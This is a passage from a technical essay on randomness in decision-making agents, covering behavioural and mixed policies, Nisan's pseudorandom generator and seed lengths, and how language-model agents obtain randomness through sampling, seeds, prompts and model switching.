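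#### The cost of finding a good policy

The choice also affects how hard it is to compute a good policy. An agent with a clock and no opponent doesn't need randomness to maximize its expected payoff. A mixed policy's expected payoff is an average over its pure policies, so at least one of them does at least as well. The same holds for behavioural policies, because with a clock each one has an equivalent mixed policy. The absentminded driver benefits from randomness only because he has no clock.

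When the agent has an opponent, mixed policies are easier to analyse than behavioural ones. Their expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of the pure policies, and in a zero-sum game the most one side can guarantee itself equals the least the other side can hold it to. With behavioural policies, the expected payoff multiplies probabilities from different decisions, and these two values can differ. In the shoot-out with behavioural policies, the shooter can guarantee a scoring probability of only 1/4, but the goalkeeper can't hold her below 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in behavioural policies exactly when the two values are equal.

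They also show that it is hard to determine whether a behavioural equilibrium exists. Even for two-player zero-sum games without absent-mindedness, distinguishing games that have an exact equilibrium from games that lack even an approximate one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. A computer could quickly check a proposed answer to a Σ₂ᵖ problem if it could instantly solve NP problems, which are those whose answers an ordinary computer can check quickly.

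Carminati and colleagues compare the two kinds of policy in zero-sum games where both players are forgetful but have a clock. Finding the policy with the best guaranteed payoff is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for behavioural policies. For mixed policies it is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a computer with the same instant solver could solve quickly, not just check. Researchers believe Δ₂ᵖ is strictly easier than Σ₂ᵖ, though ordinary computers are still thought unable to solve its hardest problems quickly.

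For mixed policies, they also give a practical method, which converts the game into one with perfect recall so that standard algorithms apply. If the original game has $|H|$ positions and at most $b$ actions at each decision, the size of their representation grows at most in proportion to

$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

where $k$ measures how much information a player can forget. With two actions per decision, each extra unit of $k$ can triple the size. The method is therefore fast when players forget little.

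Zheng and colleagues offer a method for bounding the expected payoff of behavioural policies, including those of absent-minded agents. As in the driver's case, this payoff is always a polynomial in the action probabilities. The method searches for a proof that the polynomial cannot exceed some value, by writing the value minus the polynomial as a combination of squares. For example, the identity $\frac43 - V(p) = 3(p-\frac23)^2$ proves that the driver's payoff cannot exceed $\frac43$. Harder games may need more complicated proofs, so each successive level of the method allows polynomials of higher degree.

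For a single agent, the resulting bounds converge to the best achievable payoff, and in almost all games they reach it after finitely many levels. If the agent isn't absent-minded, they always reach it by a level that depends on the number of information sets. For several players, a variant of the method converges to a behavioural equilibrium if there is one and otherwise certifies that none exists. Even approximating the best payoff for a single forgetful agent is still NP-hard in general.

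## How long a seed must be to stand in for fresh randomness

A program that draws a single seed can toss billions of coins without anyone noticing a difference from fair tosses, even though a finite-memory machine that draws at random only once cannot toss a fair coin forever. The program can do this because its pseudorandom generator adds memory. If the agent has *m* memory states and the generator's state is *k* bits long, together they form an RDD machine with up to *m* × 2^*k* memory states, so each extra bit doubles the maximum.

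If nothing outside it changes, such a machine returns to an earlier combined state within *m* × 2^*k* steps and then repeats the same actions. The classic generator that multiplies its state by 16,807 has a 31-bit state and repeats after 2,147,483,646 numbers. A program that uses a million numbers a second would use them all in 36 minutes.

The usual generators in machine-learning libraries last far longer.

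| Generator | Where it is the default | State | Numbers before it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mersenne Twister | Python's `random` module, PyTorch on a CPU | 19,937 bits | 2^19,937 − 1 |
| PCG64 | NumPy's newer interface | 128 bits | 2^128 |
| Philox 4×32 | PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs, TensorFlow | 64-bit key, 128-bit counter | 2^130 per key |
| Threefry 2×32 | JAX | 64-bit key, 64-bit counter | 2^65 per key |

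At a trillion numbers a second, PCG64 would repeat after about 10^19 years. Threefry with a single key would repeat after about 14 months, but JAX programs derive new keys as they run.

A generator's starting state is only as random as its seed, however long its period. NumPy's older seeding function accepts a single integer only if it is between 0 and 2^32 − 1, so such a seed can start the Mersenne Twister in at most 2^32 of its roughly 2^19,937 states. A user who picks a seed between 0 and 999 supplies less than ten bits of randomness, whatever the generator.

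### An observer who remembers everything

Total variation distance measures how differently two policies behave over whole runs. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

$$d = \max_E \, |P(E) - Q(E)|$$

The distance is 0 when the two policies give every event the same probability, and 1 when some event is certain under one policy and has probability zero under the other.

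Suppose an agent needs *T* fair tosses and takes them from a generator with a *k*-bit seed. There are 2^*T* equally likely sequences of fair tosses, and the generator can produce at most 2^*k* of them. Let *E* be the event that the sequence is one of those. It is certain with the generator and has probability at most 2^*k*/2^*T* with a fair coin, so

$$d \ge 1 - 2^{k-T}$$

With a 32-bit seed and 64 tosses, the generator can produce at most about 4.3 billion of the 1.8 × 10^19 possible sequences, so its distance from fresh randomness is at least 1 − 2^−32, or about 0.9999999998. With 33 tosses, the distance is already at least 1/2. For a given number of tosses, this bound depends only on the number of seeds, so a better generator would not lower it.

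To use this event as a test, an observer compares the tosses with a list of everything the generator can produce. If the list is built into the observer's rules, the observer only has to remember which entries still match. This takes at most 2^*k* memory states at any step, plus one for "no match". An observer with slightly more memory than the seed can therefore distinguish any generator from fresh randomness.

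### An observer with limited memory

Complexity theorists model an observer with limited memory as a read-once test. The test has *w* memory states, reads coin tosses one at a time, in order, and accepts or rejects based on its final state. A generator fools the test with error ε if replacing fair tosses with the generator's output changes the probability of acceptance by at most ε.

Nisan (1992), in *Pseudorandom Generators for Space-Bounded Computation*, constructed a generator that fools every such test. As Hoza (2022), in *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*, states the result, the length of its seed is

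$$O\!\left(\log T \cdot \log\frac{wT}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

bits, where *O* hides a constant factor. The seed grows with the logarithms of the run length and the number of memory states, so making a run a thousand times longer adds comparatively little to it.

The construction starts with one block *x* of *b* random bits and stretches it with hash functions. These are functions that turn one *b*-bit block into another, chosen at random from a family with a special property. Any two different inputs must have outputs that are uniformly distributed and independent of each other, over the random choice of function. With one hash function $h_1$, the generator outputs two blocks:

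$$x,\; h_1(x)$$

With a second function $h_2$, it produces these two blocks and then applies the same procedure to $h_2(x)$:

$$x,\; h_1(x),\; h_2(x),\; h_1(h_2(x))$$

Each further hash function doubles the output, so *r* functions give 2^*r* blocks.

The generator reuses *x* instead of drawing a new block, and a test with enough memory could detect this. But a test with *w* states retains only its current state when it starts the second block, and that state records only that *x* belongs to the set *A* of blocks that lead to it. Let *B* be the set of second blocks that lead from that state to a given final state. If the second block were fresh, the probability of landing in *A* and then in *B* would be the fraction of all blocks in *A* times the fraction in *B*. Nisan proves that, for nearly every hash function *h*, using $h(x)$ as the second block gives almost the same probability.

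A large set *A* contains many blocks whose hashed values are pairwise independent, so the fraction of these values that falls in *B* is usually close to *B*'s share. If *A* is small, *x* rarely falls in it, so an error there matters little. There are only *w*³ combinations of starting, middle and final states, so a single hash function can work for all of them.

Each doubling of the output at most doubles the existing error, since both halves carry it, and adds a small new error δ. After *r* doublings, the total from this source is at most (2^*r* − 1)δ. Adding the probability that the random choice of hash functions was a bad one gives

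$$\varepsilon \le (2^r - 1)\,\delta + \frac{r\,w^6}{\delta^2\, 2^b}$$

for any choice of δ. Nisan gives a family of hash functions that take 3*b* − 1 bits each to describe. With blocks of 256 bits and 12 hash functions, the seed has 256 + 12 × 767 = 9,460 bits, and the output has 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576. For a test with 2^20 memory states, setting δ to 2^−48 gives a total error below 3 in 100 billion. Fewer than ten thousand random bits can therefore replace more than a million.

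This bound limits the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. A fair coin gives 64 heads in a row with probability 2^−64, and a test with only two memory states can check for this. If exactly one of a generator's 2^32 seeds produces 64 heads, a randomly chosen seed does so with probability 2^−32. The two probabilities differ by less than one in four billion, but the event is about four billion times more likely than with a fair coin.

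### The agent and its environment as one test

To apply the theorem to an agent, we treat the agent, its environment and the scorer as a single test. The agent uses the tosses to choose actions, the environment responds, and the scorer decides at the end whether some event has occurred. The number of memory states *w* counts every combination of the states of all three.

For example, suppose an agent makes 1,048,576 choices by coin toss, each choice of *a* costs a dollar, and the scorer checks whether the run cost more than $525,000. The scorer can stop counting once the total exceeds the limit, so it needs 525,002 memory states. The agent and the environment need only one each. With fair tosses, the run exceeds the limit about 8% of the time. Using the 9,460-bit seed changes that probability by less than 3 in 100 billion, even though the total variation distance between the seeded and fair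 distributions over whole sequences is almost 1.

The memory limit applies only between blocks. Within a block of 256 tosses, the agent and its environment can do calculations of any size, as long as they carry no more than 20 bits into the next block. But real environments often carry much more. If an agent can write to a one-megabyte file, the environment alone has about 2^8,000,000 states, and the formula requires a seed longer than the file.

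#### The environment must not depend on the seed

Nisan's proof assumes that the test is fixed before the seed is drawn. Every test has some unlucky seeds, and an opponent who knows the seed can choose a test for which that seed is unlucky. A user who tries twenty seeds and keeps the one with the best score also breaks this condition, because they have fitted the seed to the environment. The theorem describes an average over drawn seeds, so it gives no guarantee for a fixed seed such as 42.

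The error bound of ε still holds when the environment makes its own random draws, as long as those draws are independent of the seed. Fixing the environment's draws leaves an ordinary read-once test, whose rules may differ from step to step. The error is at most ε for every outcome of the draws, so it is also at most ε on average.

#### The agent must read each draw once, in order

Hoza motivates this condition with the example of a person who has a single coin. She can see the latest toss, but she can look back at an earlier one only if she wrote it down, which uses memory.

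In one of his examples, a test pairs each toss in the first half of a sequence with the corresponding toss in the second half and checks whether the number of pairs with two heads is odd. If the test reads the tosses in order, the number of memory states it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. It would need only four if it could read the tosses pair by pair, because it would only have to track whether the count is odd and how the first toss of the current pair landed.

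Hoza reports that Nisan's generator can fail if the test reads the same output bits in a different order. Forbes and Kelley later built a generator that works for any order fixed in advance, but its seed is longer by another factor of log *T*.

An agent may be able to reread its random draws a few times without much harm. *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs* (Cheng, Huang and Wu, 2026) considers machines that move step by step along a tape of random bits and visit each bit at most *k* times. It proves that a read-once machine can imitate such a machine as closely as desired, with memory that grows roughly with *k*². The paper also notes that a 1994 generator by Impagliazzo, Nisan and Wigderson already fooled machines that visit each bit a constant number of times. Hoza explains that short-seed generators are far harder to build when rereading is unlimited,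 because each one would yield a specific function that provably needs a large program. Researchers are still far from proving the best possible bounds of this kind for any specific function.

In an extreme case of rereading, the absentminded driver's device restarts from the same seed at each exit. Even a perfect generator would not help him, because it would produce the same output each time.

#### The generator's own memory counts

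The generator has to store its seed. In the example, it stores 9,460 bits to fool a test with only 20 bits of memory. Nisan notes that storing the random bits is the only reason his method needs more memory than the original algorithm. If the seed is on a separate tape that the program can read in both directions, the generator itself needs only about as much memory as the algorithm.

This is why the theorem is consistent with the limits on finite-memory policies. An RDD machine can look like a fair coin when the run is long but finite and the observer has much less memory than the machine. Neither condition holds in the game of matching choices, where play never ends and the opponent can have as much memory as the agent.

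### What ordinary generators guarantee

None of the generators in the table comes with a theorem like Nisan's. Programmers use them because they are fast and their output passes large collections of statistical tests. Passing is good evidence that the output lacks patterns similar to those tested for, but some simple tests can still distinguish it from true randomness. An observer of the classic 16,807 generator can predict its next number by multiplying the last one by 16,807 and dropping the whole-number part, which requires about 31 bits of memory. The Mersenne Twister is harder to predict, but an observer who records 624 consecutive complete outputs can work out its entire state.

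Cryptographic generators protect against any test that runs in feasible time, however it uses its memory. The primer *Pseudorandom Generators* calls them "general-purpose" for this reason, and explains that they exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on such functions, but nobody has proved that any exist, and Nisan points out that their existence seems an even stronger claim than P ≠ NP. His own generator requires no unproven assumption, but it protects only against tests with limited memory.

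For an agent that works with files, databases or an intelligent opponent, the cryptographic guarantee is more useful, since no realistic seed is long enough to satisfy the memory-based theorem. The seed must still be too long for an opponent to guess by trying every possibility. An opponent who knows which program the agent runs can try all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds on an ordinary computer, find the one that matches the agent's actions so far, and predict its later actions. Adding bits soon makes this search infeasible, and cryptographers commonly use 128 or 256.

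### How short could a seed be?

According to Hoza, the optimal seed length is proportional to log(*wT*/ε). In the example with a million tosses and a million memory states, that logarithm is about 75 for an error of 2^−35. Nisan's formula multiplies it by log *T*, which is 20, and constant factors account for the rest of the 9,460 bits.

Researchers have tried for more than thirty years to remove the extra factor. Cohen, Doron and Goldgraber (2026) report in *A Forward–Backward Weight Analysis of INW for Permutation Branching Programs* that even for tests with four memory states, no known explicit generator has a seed that grows more slowly than the square of log *T*. Generators with shorter seeds are known only for two and three states.

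Restricting the test helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that a seed of order

$$\left(\log w + \log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)\log T$$

is enough if no step of the test ever merges two memory states into one. A scorer that counts *a*'s and starts again from zero after every tenth meets this condition. A scorer that records whether *a* has ever occurred does not, because its "yes" state absorbs runs that were previously in "no". The improved bound therefore leaves out some of the simplest questions about irreversible actions.

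A seed can also be shorter when the run is short compared with the memory. *Near-Optimal Space and Time Cut Sparsification in Turnstile Streams* (2026) uses a generator for this case in an algorithm that summarises a changing network as updates arrive. For an algorithm with *S* bits of memory, the generator stretches a seed slightly longer than *S* bits into *S*^*q* bits, where *q* is any chosen constant. The added probability of failure shrinks as *S* grows.

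Another approach gives each seed a weight, which can be negative, so that errors can cancel. Hoza describes a generator of this kind with a seed of order log(*wT*) · log *T* + log(1/ε), which is much shorter when ε is tiny. The generator is useful for calculating an event's probability by going through all the seeds, but an agent cannot use it to act, because no seed can be drawn with negative probability.

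Researchers wanted short seeds partly to settle whether small-memory algorithms need randomness at all. If the conjecture L = BPL is true, a deterministic algorithm can do whatever a randomised algorithm with logarithmic memory can do, using only a constant factor more memory. In the best result in Hoza's survey, replacing a randomised algorithm that uses memory *S* takes a deterministic algorithm about *S*^1.5 / √(log *S*). In autumn 2026, OpenAI claimed a proof of the full conjecture. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists it among the 722 AI-written manuscripts that the company released on 6 October, none of which had been peer reviewed when Xie wrote. Cheng and colleagues note that the result, if true, also covers algorithms that visit each random bit up to a fixed number of times. Cohen and colleagues observe that the argument does not construct a generator of this kind, so even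 a correct proof would not provide shorter seeds.

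## Where language-model agents draw their randomness

If we treat pseudorandom numbers as fresh random draws, a language-model agent's classification under the three-letter code depends mainly on what the surrounding program keeps between steps.

### Language models in the three-letter code

The classification below applies Main and Randour's definitions to language models, which they do not discuss. It treats each reply as one action, and the text that the program carries into the next step as the memory state.

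| Agent | What it carries forward | Where chance enters | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | full transcript | nowhere | DDD |
| Sampling | full transcript | outputs | DRD |
| Sampling, old messages dropped | recent messages | outputs | DRD |
| Sampling, hidden reasoning discarded | public conversation | outputs | DRD |
| Sampling, hidden reasoning or sampled summaries kept | conversation or summary, plus private text | outputs and updates | DRR |
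| One of several models drawn per run, then sampling | transcript and the drawn model | initial state and outputs | RRD |
| One random string drawn per run, then greedy decoding | transcript and the string | initial state | RDD |

An agent that samples and keeps its full transcript is a DRD machine that can see its own actions. The program adds each reply to the transcript deterministically. The context window (the most text the model can read at once) limits the agent to a finite number of memory states, but that number is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible transcripts of 1,000 tokens. As long as the run fits in the window, the agent has perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem applies.

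If a run outgrows the context window and the program drops the oldest messages, the agent is still a DRD machine but no longer has perfect recall. It may pick a file name at random, lose the message that contains it, and later pick a different one. If the remaining text is identical at two points in the run, the agent cannot tell them apart, just as the absentminded driver cannot tell one intersection from the other.

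Many models write hidden reasoning before each reply. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, point out that standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning between turns. It then affects only the current reply, and the agent's memory is the public conversation. If the program keeps the reasoning, two runs with the same public conversation can have different memories, so the updates are random. (If we counted every hidden token as an action, this agent would be DRD, because it would simply be recording its own actions.)

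When the model writes summaries by sampling, the memory updates are random too. In one design that Baldelli and colleagues tested, the model rewrites its whole private memory every turn at temperature 0.3, so identical conversations can produce different memories. DRR machines belong to the strongest class only in the sense that they can produce more kinds of random behaviour. A summary can still leave out a fact that the agent needs later.

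### Next-token prediction as Kuhn's quotient

Language models learn from text by many different writers. Each document usually has one writer from start to finish, so we can think of the source as drawing a writer once and staying with that choice. A model that samples one token at a time can still reproduce this source exactly, for the same reason that a behavioural policy can reproduce a mixed one. The next-token probabilities it needs are

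$$P(x \mid \text{text}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{text})\, P(x \mid s, \text{text})$$

where $s$ runs over the possible writers. The weight $P(s \mid \text{text})$ is the posterior probability of writer $s$, meaning the probability that $s$ is the writer given the text so far. This is Kuhn's quotient, extended to writers whose own choices are partly random. Main and Randour describe the finite-memory version of this construction as postponing the initial draw.

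Suppose half the documents in a collection come from a writer who chooses "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" otherwise, and half come from a writer who chooses "tea" 20% of the time. The first word is "tea" with probability 0.55. After one "tea", the probability that the first writer wrote the document rises from 1/2 to 9/11, and the next word is "tea" with probability 0.77. After two, the probability that the next word is "tea" is 0.87. If the first word is "coffee", the probability that the next one is "tea" falls to 0.28.

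If a model samples with these odds, about half its long documents are 90% tea and the rest are 20% tea, as in the originals, even though the model never picks a writer. A model that uses only the previous word writes "tea" with probability 0.77 after "tea" and 0.28 after "coffee", so in the long run every document is about 55% tea. That matches the average across the collection, but not the proportion used by any writer in it.

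*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots in similar terms. On this account, a chatbot maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the conversation continues, rather than committing to one character in advance as an actor with a script would. The quotient makes this precise for an ideal predictor. Real models only approximate the probabilities, and developers train them further to favour particular characters.

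### Can a model make a secret choice?

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their account with twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object at the start, but a chatbot that keeps no hidden notes doesn't. It generates each answer to fit the previous ones.

A chatbot playing a guessing game with four equally likely objects (a cat, a dog, a brick and a spoon) can start without picking one. It can answer yes to "Is it alive?" with probability 1/2 and, if it does, answer yes to "Does it bark?" with probability 1/2. Each object is still the final answer a quarter of the time, as it would be if the chatbot had picked one at the start, so you can't tell from a single game which method it used.

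Replaying part of the game can show that the chatbot never picked an object. Shanahan and colleagues suggest asking it to reveal its object, then regenerating that reply. It will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers, which could not happen if it had really picked one. Outcome-equivalence concerns only complete single runs, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will look the same to an observer who can compare several continuations of the same run. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a classroom game and compares it with the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions, where the object emerges only from the questions.

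In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Each model's transcript was then identical in every run, so its state was too, and it could not have made different choices in different runs. When Shkolnikov asked afterwards which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten.

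The models answered consistently with a secret choice once the text contained one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov let a model sample a choice and added it to the transcript, the model's later answers matched that choice about 99% of the time. Answers changed under repeated questioning only when no choice had been recorded. Other researchers had interpreted such changes as drift in the model's beliefs.

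Drawing a seed is not the same as choosing an object. If we count the generator's state as part of the agent, the seed determines how the agent will answer any particular series of questions. But the same seed may lead to "cat" after one series and "spoon" after another. The seed can also spoil the regeneration test. If the program restarts the generator from the same seed, the chatbot names the same object every time and appears to have chosen it in advance.

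#### A test with forked conversations

Baldelli and colleagues tested models as hosts of Hangman and as patients with a secret diagnosis. After four turns, they split the conversation into several copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the secret. In the others, they took five candidates that fitted the conversation, including the revealed secret, and asked whether each was the secret. To pass, a model had to confirm the revealed secret and deny the other four candidates. Each score comes from 50 conversations.

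| Memory | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes rewritten every turn by a fixed procedure | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges cover four models, two each from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. The private notes were typically under 100 tokens long, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. Four existing memory systems, which retrieve information from past conversation, scored at most 14% on Hangman.

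We should expect scores about this low from an agent that has not chosen a secret. Suppose *N* secrets are still equally likely, and the agent answers each copy of the conversation separately, saying yes with the correct probability, 1/*N*. It passes with probability (1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*)^4, which is at most 8.2%. If a hundred words are still possible, it denies all five candidates 95% of the time. Baldelli and colleagues often saw this pattern in the smaller GPT-OSS model and interpret it as a preference for rejecting candidates when unsure. The denials could also be the correct answers to the questions taken separately.

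They also claim to prove that an agent with only the public conversation cannot both leave more than one secret possible and answer consistently with a fixed secret. Their proof compares two games with the same conversation but different secrets, where the next question requires different answers. Because the agent sees the same text in both games, it must give each possible answer with the same probability in both.

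The proof rules out less than the theorem suggests. The paper's definition of consistency requires only that one fixed secret fit all the replies. An agent that uses Kuhn's quotient meets this requirement in every finished game, because its replies always leave at least one possible secret. An agent that plays the same word in every game also meets it. The proof does rule out a secret that differs between two runs while their public conversations are still the same, which is what the forked test checks for.

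Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested fixing this by recording the object in a hidden monologue or, in coded form, in the visible conversation. The high scores of agents with private notes support their suggestion.

### One generator, a reset generator or fresh draws

An agent typically calls its model many times in a run, and the program can supply random numbers for these calls in three ways:

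- It can start one generator at the beginning of the run and let it continue from call to call.
- It can restart the generator from the same seed at every call.
- It can make fresh draws at every call, for example by picking a new random seed each time.

A continuing generator gives nearly the same behaviour as fresh draws if its output is hard to distinguish from independent random numbers. A reset generator does not, however good it is, because it gives every call the same numbers. In the ten-choice example, an agent that makes each choice in a separate call with even odds would get the same first number each time, so it would play *a* ten times or *b* ten times. The run would contain one random choice instead of ten, even as the transcript grows, provided the odds stay even.

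Retries show the difference most clearly. Suppose an agent attempts a task, fails, and returns to exactly the same state, up to a total of five attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 over the random draws. With fresh draws, at least one attempt succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

If the program draws a seed for the run and resets to it before every attempt, all five attempts are identical, and the probability is 0.3.

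| Random numbers | At least one success in five | Average successes if all five attempts run |
|---|---|---|
| One generator for the run | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Generator reset at each attempt | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Fresh draws at each attempt | 0.83 | 1.5 |

The last column shows why the success rate per attempt would not reveal the problem. With a fixed seed, repeating the experiment never changes whether any attempt succeeds. At least one attempt would succeed for about 83% of seeds with a continuing generator and about 30% with a reset generator.

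The figure of 0.83 holds only if the agent has a 30% chance of solving this particular task on each attempt. An agent that always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 0.3, but fresh draws do not make its retries more useful. The attempts must also start from the same state. Many programs add the error message to the transcript before trying again, which changes the model's scores, so the model may reply differently even if the generator is reset.

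Resetting the generator can also trap an agent in a loop. If the program drops old messages and the agent returns to an earlier state with the same text in view, it repeats the action it took there before. If nothing outside the agent changes, it loops forever. With fresh draws and a 30% chance of leaving the loop on each round, it would have less than a 3% chance of still being there after ten rounds.

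### Putting the randomness into the prompt

Randomness can also enter through the text the model reads. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that each began with a meaningless random string. At test time they supplied new strings and used greedy decoding, so the string was the only source of randomness. They call this seed-conditioning. In the three-letter code it is RDD, a mixed policy that the model has learned to carry out.

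The experiments used four small tasks that require planning ahead. In one, a model learns a network of parents and children and must write two siblings followed by their parent. In another, it must name three points of a network that are all connected to each other. In the other two, the model must write a scrambled list of connections that form a circle or a line when put in order. A model's score is the proportion of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from each other.

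With random strings, greedy decoding produced varied outputs and scored about as well as temperature sampling, or better in some settings. Longer strings gave higher scores. Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, scored close to zero with temperature sampling alone because it kept producing the same few outputs. The results for a much smaller GPT-2 model were less clear. In two of the four tasks, random strings helped it only when the sampling software restricted each draw to the 50 most probable tokens.

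By Kuhn's theorem, a model that draws at every token could in principle do just as well, but the right odds may be harder to learn. In the sibling task, a model that settles on a parent first only has to learn each parent's children. For *m* parents with *n* children each, Nagarajan and colleagues estimate that this takes a number of examples proportional to *mn*, while learning the odds of the second sibling directly from the first takes a number proportional to *mn*². With 10 parents and 100 children each, *mn* is 1,000 and *mn*² is 100,000.

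Nagarajan and colleagues speculate that a seed helps the model work out one plan instead of averaging over many. They say they do not understand why arbitrary strings work. Their method requires special training, and they have not shown that it helps on realistic data. Even without such training, a random prefix can make an existing chat model's output more varied. In *Moir* (2026), OLMo-2-7B-Instruct began more than 52% of its texts with the same formatting marker when it had no prompt. Adding one random token at the start reduced the share of texts with the most common opening to 0.66%.

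#### String Seed of Thought

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a method that needs no training, in which the model is told to write a random string and calculate its choice from it. For example, suppose the model should answer "heads" 30% of the time. It could add up the standard character codes of its string and answer "heads" if the last digit of the sum is 0, 1 or 2. If it writes "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243, so the answer is tails. Models often devised such sums themselves, and sometimes used more complicated formulas when the options had unequal odds.

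In the main experiment, Misaki and Akiba asked five models for 100 answers at a time and repeated this ten times. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far the answers were from the requested odds. The table gives averages in thousandths. Even a pseudorandom generator does not score zero, because 100 draws rarely match the odds exactly.

| Model and requested odds | Ordinary prompt | String Seed of Thought | Pseudorandom generator |
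|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 30% and 70% | 117.28 | 9.59 | 1.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 30% and 70% | 69.58 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1, nine options | 138.21 | 18.06 | 13.72 |
| QwQ-32B, fair coin | 2.43 | 3.39 | 1.85 |

GPT-4o's score of 117.28 is exactly what a model would get by always answering "tails". The method improved every combination of model and task except QwQ-32B on the fair coin, where the ordinary prompt already worked well. With DeepSeek-R1, it also did better than raising the temperature, adding example answers to the prompt, or using 50 wordings of the question.

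With the method, DeepSeek-R1 also gave more varied answers to open questions. On a set of questions from NoveltyBench, a test of variety, an average of 6.19 out of eight responses per question were distinct, compared with 4.70 for a prompt that only asked for variety and 5.57 at temperature 1. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves, the method kept the model's average score near zero, while a model told to play at random did worse.

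The randomness still comes from the token draws that produce the string. If a program resets the generator before each call and sends the same prompt, the model writes the same string and gives the same answer. Misaki and Akiba avoided this by using a different seed for every call.

A biased string can still give nearly fair answers if its characters are independent. Suppose each character code is odd with probability 0.6, and the model answers "heads" if the sum is even. The sum is odd with probability 0.6 for one character, 0.48 for two and 0.50016 for five. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound of this kind for independent characters. Their bound for dependent characters requires a randomly chosen hash function and some remaining uncertainty about every character.

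Models do not always write such strings, or use the whole string when they do. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that model-written strings contain systematic biases and repeated patterns that carry over to the answers. The paper proposes comparing two strings so that their biases partly cancel. Misaki and Akiba found that a model may use only the first character of the string, and that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail at the arithmetic.

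The program can avoid biased strings by supplying the random string itself. Misaki and Akiba found that this also helped, although less than a string the model wrote when the options had unequal odds. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes this approach among its comparison methods, with the model instructed not to write a new string. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) cites earlier evidence that leading models can use supplied seeds to produce samples with the requested odds but sample badly on their own. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) recommends leaving the draw to an external sampler that tracks its seed and state. This is safer when the odds must be exact, because the model only has to use the result.

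### A new model at every step

A program can also draw the model itself at random, either once per run or at every step. The SWE-bench team, whose benchmark has agents fix real software bugs, tried drawing at every step. Before each action, their agent chose with equal odds between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, and the chosen model read the whole transcript so far. The agent solved 39 of 50 tasks, compared with 33 for Sonnet 4 alone and 32 for GPT-5 alone.

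Picking one of the two models at random and using it for the whole run would solve 32.5 tasks on average. Changing the odds could not raise this average above 33, the better model's score. The other mixtures scored much closer to the average of their models' separate scores, or below it.

| Models | New draw at every step | Average with one draw per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32.5 |
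| GPT-5, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 20 | 24 |

This is consistent with Kuhn's theorem. Per-step draws can reproduce one draw per run, but only if the odds at each step match the posterior probability of each model given the steps so far. If GPT-5 was much more likely than Sonnet 4 to have written those steps, it must also be much more likely to write the next one. The SWE-bench agent used even odds at every step, so a run could switch between the models and contain a sequence of steps that neither would be likely to produce alone.

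The score of 39 is the best of five mixtures, and chance alone typically moves a score on 50 tasks by about three. Better evidence comes from a larger test in which the two models alternated and solved 333 of 500 tasks, again more than either model alone. Alternating involves no random choice of model, so the improvement seems to come from combining the models within a run rather than from random switching.

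## Whether the same seed gives the same output

A seeded run repeats exactly only if the model's scores are the same each time, and on most servers they are not, so a user who sends the same prompt and seed to the same model twice may get two different texts. This can happen even with greedy decoding, where the seed has no effect.

A repeatable run is not necessarily a typical one. The coin-tossing agent with the fixed seed 12345 makes the same ten choices every time, so an observer never sees the other 1,023 sequences that a fair coin could produce. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic inference is harmful because variability is essential to how language models work. Engineers who want repeatable runs have the narrower aim of finding out why a run changed.

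### How a rounding error becomes a different text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Language models commonly use a format called BF16, in which the numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

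- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. The nearest number that BF16 can store is 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

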